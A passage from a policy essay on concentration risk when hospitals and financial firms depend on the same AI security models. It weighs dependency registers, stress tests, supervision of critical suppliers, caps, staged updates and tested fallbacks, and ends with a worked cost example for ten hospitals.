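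A central bank can stop a panic because it can quickly create as much cash as banks need. No government can train repair crews as fast, which is why Sygnia had to turn victims away in October. But software is easy to copy, so a government could keep a tested open-weight model, and enough computing power to run it, for hospitals that suddenly lost their usual one. This would be fairly close to a lender of last resort for hospitals that lose a model, but it would not help a hospital whose records had already been stolen.

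### Finding out who depends on what

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts that also lists the subcontractors behind its critical services, and must give the register to its supervisor. Supervisors can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms rely on.

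AI defenders could keep a similar register that lists, for each security product, the base model, the software around it and the firm that tested it. Mehta's list of connections between laboratories also includes training data, cloud providers and employees who move between them. Financial regulators could add AI models to the registers they already collect. A health ministry or public insurer could require hospitals to keep a register in order to be paid.

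Reporting would mostly mean paperwork for a hospital, but the hospital can't report what its vendors won't disclose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Microsoft, gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know its risks: the supplier may keep them confidential, the supplier may not know about them, or they may appear only when several companies' technologies are combined. It concludes that regulation has to reach suppliers as well as users. In this case, vendors would need a duty to name the models they build on and to tell customers when they change them.

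An attacker could also use the register to find which model, if defeated, would give access to the most hospitals. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the details confidential and publishing only aggregate figures, such as the share of a region's emergency beds that depend on the most common model.

Even a complete register would show only who shares what, so the regulator would also need to test whether tools from different suppliers miss the same attacks.

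### Stress tests that take a model away

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests, and described the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see" (*Artificial intelligence in financial services*, 2026). Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but set no date for one. She wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and was developing simulations to test whether AI trading agents would all buy or sell together.

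The Bank's 2027 test of how well financial firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns will include a scenario based on the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In October 2026 an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, and authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating their responses to several AI incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

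A test for AI defenders could begin by removing a widely used model for 19 days, the length of the American withdrawal in June. Each defender would have to show what it would switch to, how long the switch would take and which services would continue in the meantime.

The regulator would then need to check all the plans together. Suppose 30 hospitals use one company's model and each plans to switch to the same backup company, which has spare capacity for ten. Each hospital's security team would find that its plan works when tested alone, but if all 30 hospitals tried to switch on the same morning, 20 would fail.

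Testing takes staff time, and switching off a live security tool exposes a hospital to real attacks, so most tests would have to run on copies of systems or during quiet periods. A more serious problem is that the American stress tests seem to have made banks' lending more alike, and hospitals could likewise converge on whatever substitute did best in the regulator's scenario. The regulator can reduce this risk by testing whether emergency care continues, rather than rating hospitals' tools, and by changing the scenario each year. It should also be able to reject a plan that works for one hospital but not for all of them at once.

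### Stricter duties for suppliers that many depend on

Making a shared supplier more reliable directly reduces the risk of a common shock, and no customer has to change its tools.

Britain and the EU already supervise some suppliers for this reason. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could endanger financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The first four "critical third parties" came under supervision on July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They are the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

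These companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The government chooses the companies, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Under DORA, European authorities designate critical technology suppliers in a similar way. If a supplier doesn't cooperate with an investigation, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

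No company that mainly develops AI models was among the first four British designations, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to such models through their clouds. Breeden wrote that an AI supplier could be designated if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Central banks have become more worried about this kind of dependence since then. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. According to Breeden, the Financial Stability Board is prioritizing sound practices for financial institutions' use of AI this year.

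Britain took five years to get from the warning to the first designation, and a security product can change its underlying model several times in that period. The British regime also covers only services to financial firms. Hospitals may benefit if Microsoft improves a system that they and banks both use, but the regulators can't require Microsoft to protect hospitals. Other sectors would need their own rules, or a general law covering suppliers that essential services depend on.

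Supervision may also increase the dependence it is meant to make safer. Mehta acknowledges that only large companies can easily afford to comply with heavy rules, and customers may treat a supervised supplier as officially approved. The FCA tries to prevent that impression by stating that designation isn't authorization and that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. If a supplier's share still grows, its failures may become rarer but larger. That could be a good trade, though probably only where failures are reversible.

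### Limits on concentration

A regulator could instead limit how many defenders use one supplier, or require each defender to keep an alternative supplier. Geer and his colleagues proposed such a limit for operating systems in 2003. DORA makes financial firms consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, but neither DORA nor the British regime caps a supplier's share. For hospitals, the easiest way to impose a cap would be through public purchasing.

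Requiring defenders to use different tools has three main drawbacks. Some defenders have to use a weaker tool than they would have chosen. Together, the defenders have more software to secure, since each tool can have its own flaws. They also need more kinds of expertise. Big hospitals can spread the added expense over many patients, so a rule that treated all hospitals alike would be hardest on small ones.

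A cap might also achieve little if the vendors have all adapted the same base model. A cap on base models would be better, but it would need the register described above and a way to decide when a modified model counts as a different one.

### Can equally good models make different mistakes?

Variety would be much easier to achieve if suppliers could train equally accurate models that made different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when a single set of training data is enough to produce such models. They consider models that sort items into two classes, such as safe and malicious files, and measure the chance that all of the models get the same item wrong. Whether a single set is enough depends on why a model makes a mistake.

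One cause is the random choices involved in training. If a model misjudges a file because of an unlucky choice, training it again on the same data with fresh choices will often correct the mistake. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training works well if the method is stable, meaning that its verdict on a file rarely changes when someone replaces the data with another sample of the same kind. Let *q* be the chance that one model misjudges a particular file, and let ρ be the chance that its verdict changes with a new sample. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that *k* separately trained models all misjudge the file is at most

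(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*.

With *q* at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the chance that all three misjudge the file is at most 0.8% for at least nine datasets in ten. If each model had its own dataset, that chance would be only about 0.01%. Stable methods also need much more data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model separate data unless someone needs stability for another reason.

The other cause is missing data. Suppose one in 10,000 malicious files uses a certain disguise, and a model can recognize the disguise only if it has seen an example. Every model trained on the same data will then miss the disguise if no example is there:

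| Files in the shared training data | Chance that the disguise is missing |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 46,000 | 1% |
| 92,000 | 0.01% |

Training more models on the same files doesn't change these figures, and splitting the files between suppliers doesn't make a joint miss less likely. If two suppliers each train on half of the 46,000 files, each has a 10% chance of missing the disguise, and there is a 1% chance that both miss it. If both train on all the files, each has a 1% chance of missing it, and the chance that both miss it is still 1%. Pooling the files therefore cuts each supplier's miss rate for this disguise to a tenth without raising the joint rate.

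Defenders can therefore share examples of attacks and still use different tools. Planted files are an exception, because sharing them could let one poisoned source affect every model. Cohen and colleagues also find that, averaged over all kinds of input, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset often make fewer joint mistakes than two copies of one model trained on all of it.

The results are mathematical and concern fairly simple classifiers. Models that share pretrained parts, as most AI security products probably do, remain a topic for future work. For now, the theory gives regulators a reason to ask suppliers for new sources of data about attacks, and to doubt a supplier that promises retraining alone will give its product different blind spots.

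### Staged updates

In a staged update, the supplier sends a change to a small group of customers first and checks for problems before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Suppliers can stage updates voluntarily, as CrowdStrike now does, and large customers can demand staged updates in contracts. Regulators could require them of designated suppliers.

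The drawback is slower protection, and because attackers now exploit newly public flaws within hours, a day's delay can leave most customers exposed. But installing fixes quickly is dangerous too. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) explains that AI will force firms to install fixes faster and more often, and that this "could itself become a source of systemic operational risk" by causing errors and outages.

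A supplier should delay an update for a short trial if the delay would cost its customers less than the trial would save them on average. Suppose one update in 10,000 would do $5.4 billion of damage, the estimated direct loss to Fortune 500 companies from the CrowdStrike failure, and the trial would always catch it. The trial would then save an average of $540,000 per update. The delay will probably cost less than that for a routine change, but this is less likely for a fix to a flaw that criminals are already using. Even an urgent fix can usually go to a few machines for several minutes first.

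Releasing updates in stages works best for faults that people notice immediately, such as a computer crash. If a new version of an AI model starts to miss a certain kind of attack, the first customers may not notice, and the supplier will then send the update to everyone. Staged updates for AI models therefore also need a set of test attacks that each new version has to catch.

### Tested fallbacks

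A fallback is what a defender uses when its main tool is unavailable. It may be a second company's model, an open-weight model on the defender's own machines, or staff who can do the essential work themselves. A regulator could require defenders to switch to their fallback once or twice a year and report how long the switch took.

Security teams need regular practice working without their AI tools because unused skills fade. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model financial markets in which investors' own judgment deteriorates as they rely more on similar AI systems, which makes a monoculture harder to leave than to enter. Security teams may have the same problem. If a team's ability to work without its AI tool halved with each year of disuse, a quarter of it would remain after two years. Drills that fully restored the skill every three months would keep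 it above 84% of its original level.

Fallbacks also provide variety with a smaller increase in missed attacks than a cap does. Suppose every hospital uses the same tool, which misses 5% of attacks, and keeps a fallback that misses 10%. A hospital that uses its fallback for 19 days raises its average miss rate that year by about 0.3 percentage points. Using the weaker tool all year would raise the rate by five percentage points. Hospitals can also keep different fallbacks, which makes them less likely to overwhelm one substitute supplier.

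But a hospital can switch to a fallback only once it knows that its main tool has failed. A fallback will therefore help if the main tool crashes or is withdrawn, but not if it misses an intruder and nobody notices. To guard against unnoticed failures, the hospital needs a second tool already running alongside the first.

### A choice for ten hospitals

Suppose a health authority is responsible for ten hospitals. Each can afford one AI security tool, or two if the authority provides extra money. The authority makes these assumptions:

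- One serious attack reaches all ten hospitals each year. The better tool misses it 5% of the time and the other tool 10%, independently. A hospital closes if nothing stops the attack.
- Each tool has a 2% chance per year of a faulty update that closes every hospital running it. Staged updates reduce this to 0.2%.
- Each tool also has a 2% chance per year of being withdrawn, which closes every hospital with nothing to replace it. Tested fallbacks reduce this to 0.2%. At a hospital with both tools, each serves as the other's fallback.
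- As in the earlier example, repair crews can reopen two hospitals a week, so ten that close together are shut for a total of 30 weeks. Five are shut for a total of nine.

| Choice | Average hospital closes | All ten close | Average total closure per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the better tool | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.6 weeks |
| Five use each tool | 11.2% | 1.2% | 2.2 weeks |
| All use the better tool, with staged updates and fallbacks | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1.6 weeks |
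| Five use each tool, with staged updates and fallbacks | 7.9% | 0.6% | 1.5 weeks |
| All use both tools | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.3 weeks |
| All use both tools, with staged updates | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.3 weeks |

The authority should start with staged updates and tested fallbacks, because they cut the total closure time from 2.6 weeks to 1.6 without requiring any hospital to accept a weaker tool.

If it can afford to, it should then buy the second tool for every hospital, which would save another 1.3 weeks of closure a year across the ten hospitals. If closing a hospital for a week costs $10 million, the second tool is worth up to about $13 million a year. Giving every hospital both tools without staging the updates would lose much of this benefit, because each hospital would be exposed to both suppliers' mistakes.

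If there is no money for a second tool, the choice is harder. Splitting the hospitals between the two tools barely changes the average closure time, but it cuts the chance of all ten closing from 5.4% to 0.6%. That would matter a great deal in an isolated region, but much less in a city with other hospitals nearby. The five hospitals with the weaker tool would each close in 10.4% of years instead of 5.4%. They would be taking on that extra risk for everyone else's benefit, so the authority should probably pay for extra staff or backup equipment there.

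Before buying the second tool, the authority should check two of its assumptions. If the tools share a weakness and both miss the attack 3% of the time, rather than the assumed 0.5%, all ten hospitals would close in 3.4% of years under the last choice in the table. That choice would still have the lowest average closure time, but the second tool would be worth much less. Running both tools on the same test attacks would let the authority estimate how often both miss.

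It should also check whether one government could withdraw both tools with a single order. If the two withdrawals always happened together, all ten hospitals would close in 2.9% of years. Having an open-weight model on the hospitals' own machines would bring that back down to 1.1%, if the model worked nine times in ten.

Finally, the hospitals need enough staff to run both tools properly. If the extra work left their security teams so overworked that 5% of attacks got past both tools, each hospital would close about as often as if it used only the better tool, with staged updates and a tested fallback. The authority would then have paid for the second tool without any benefit.
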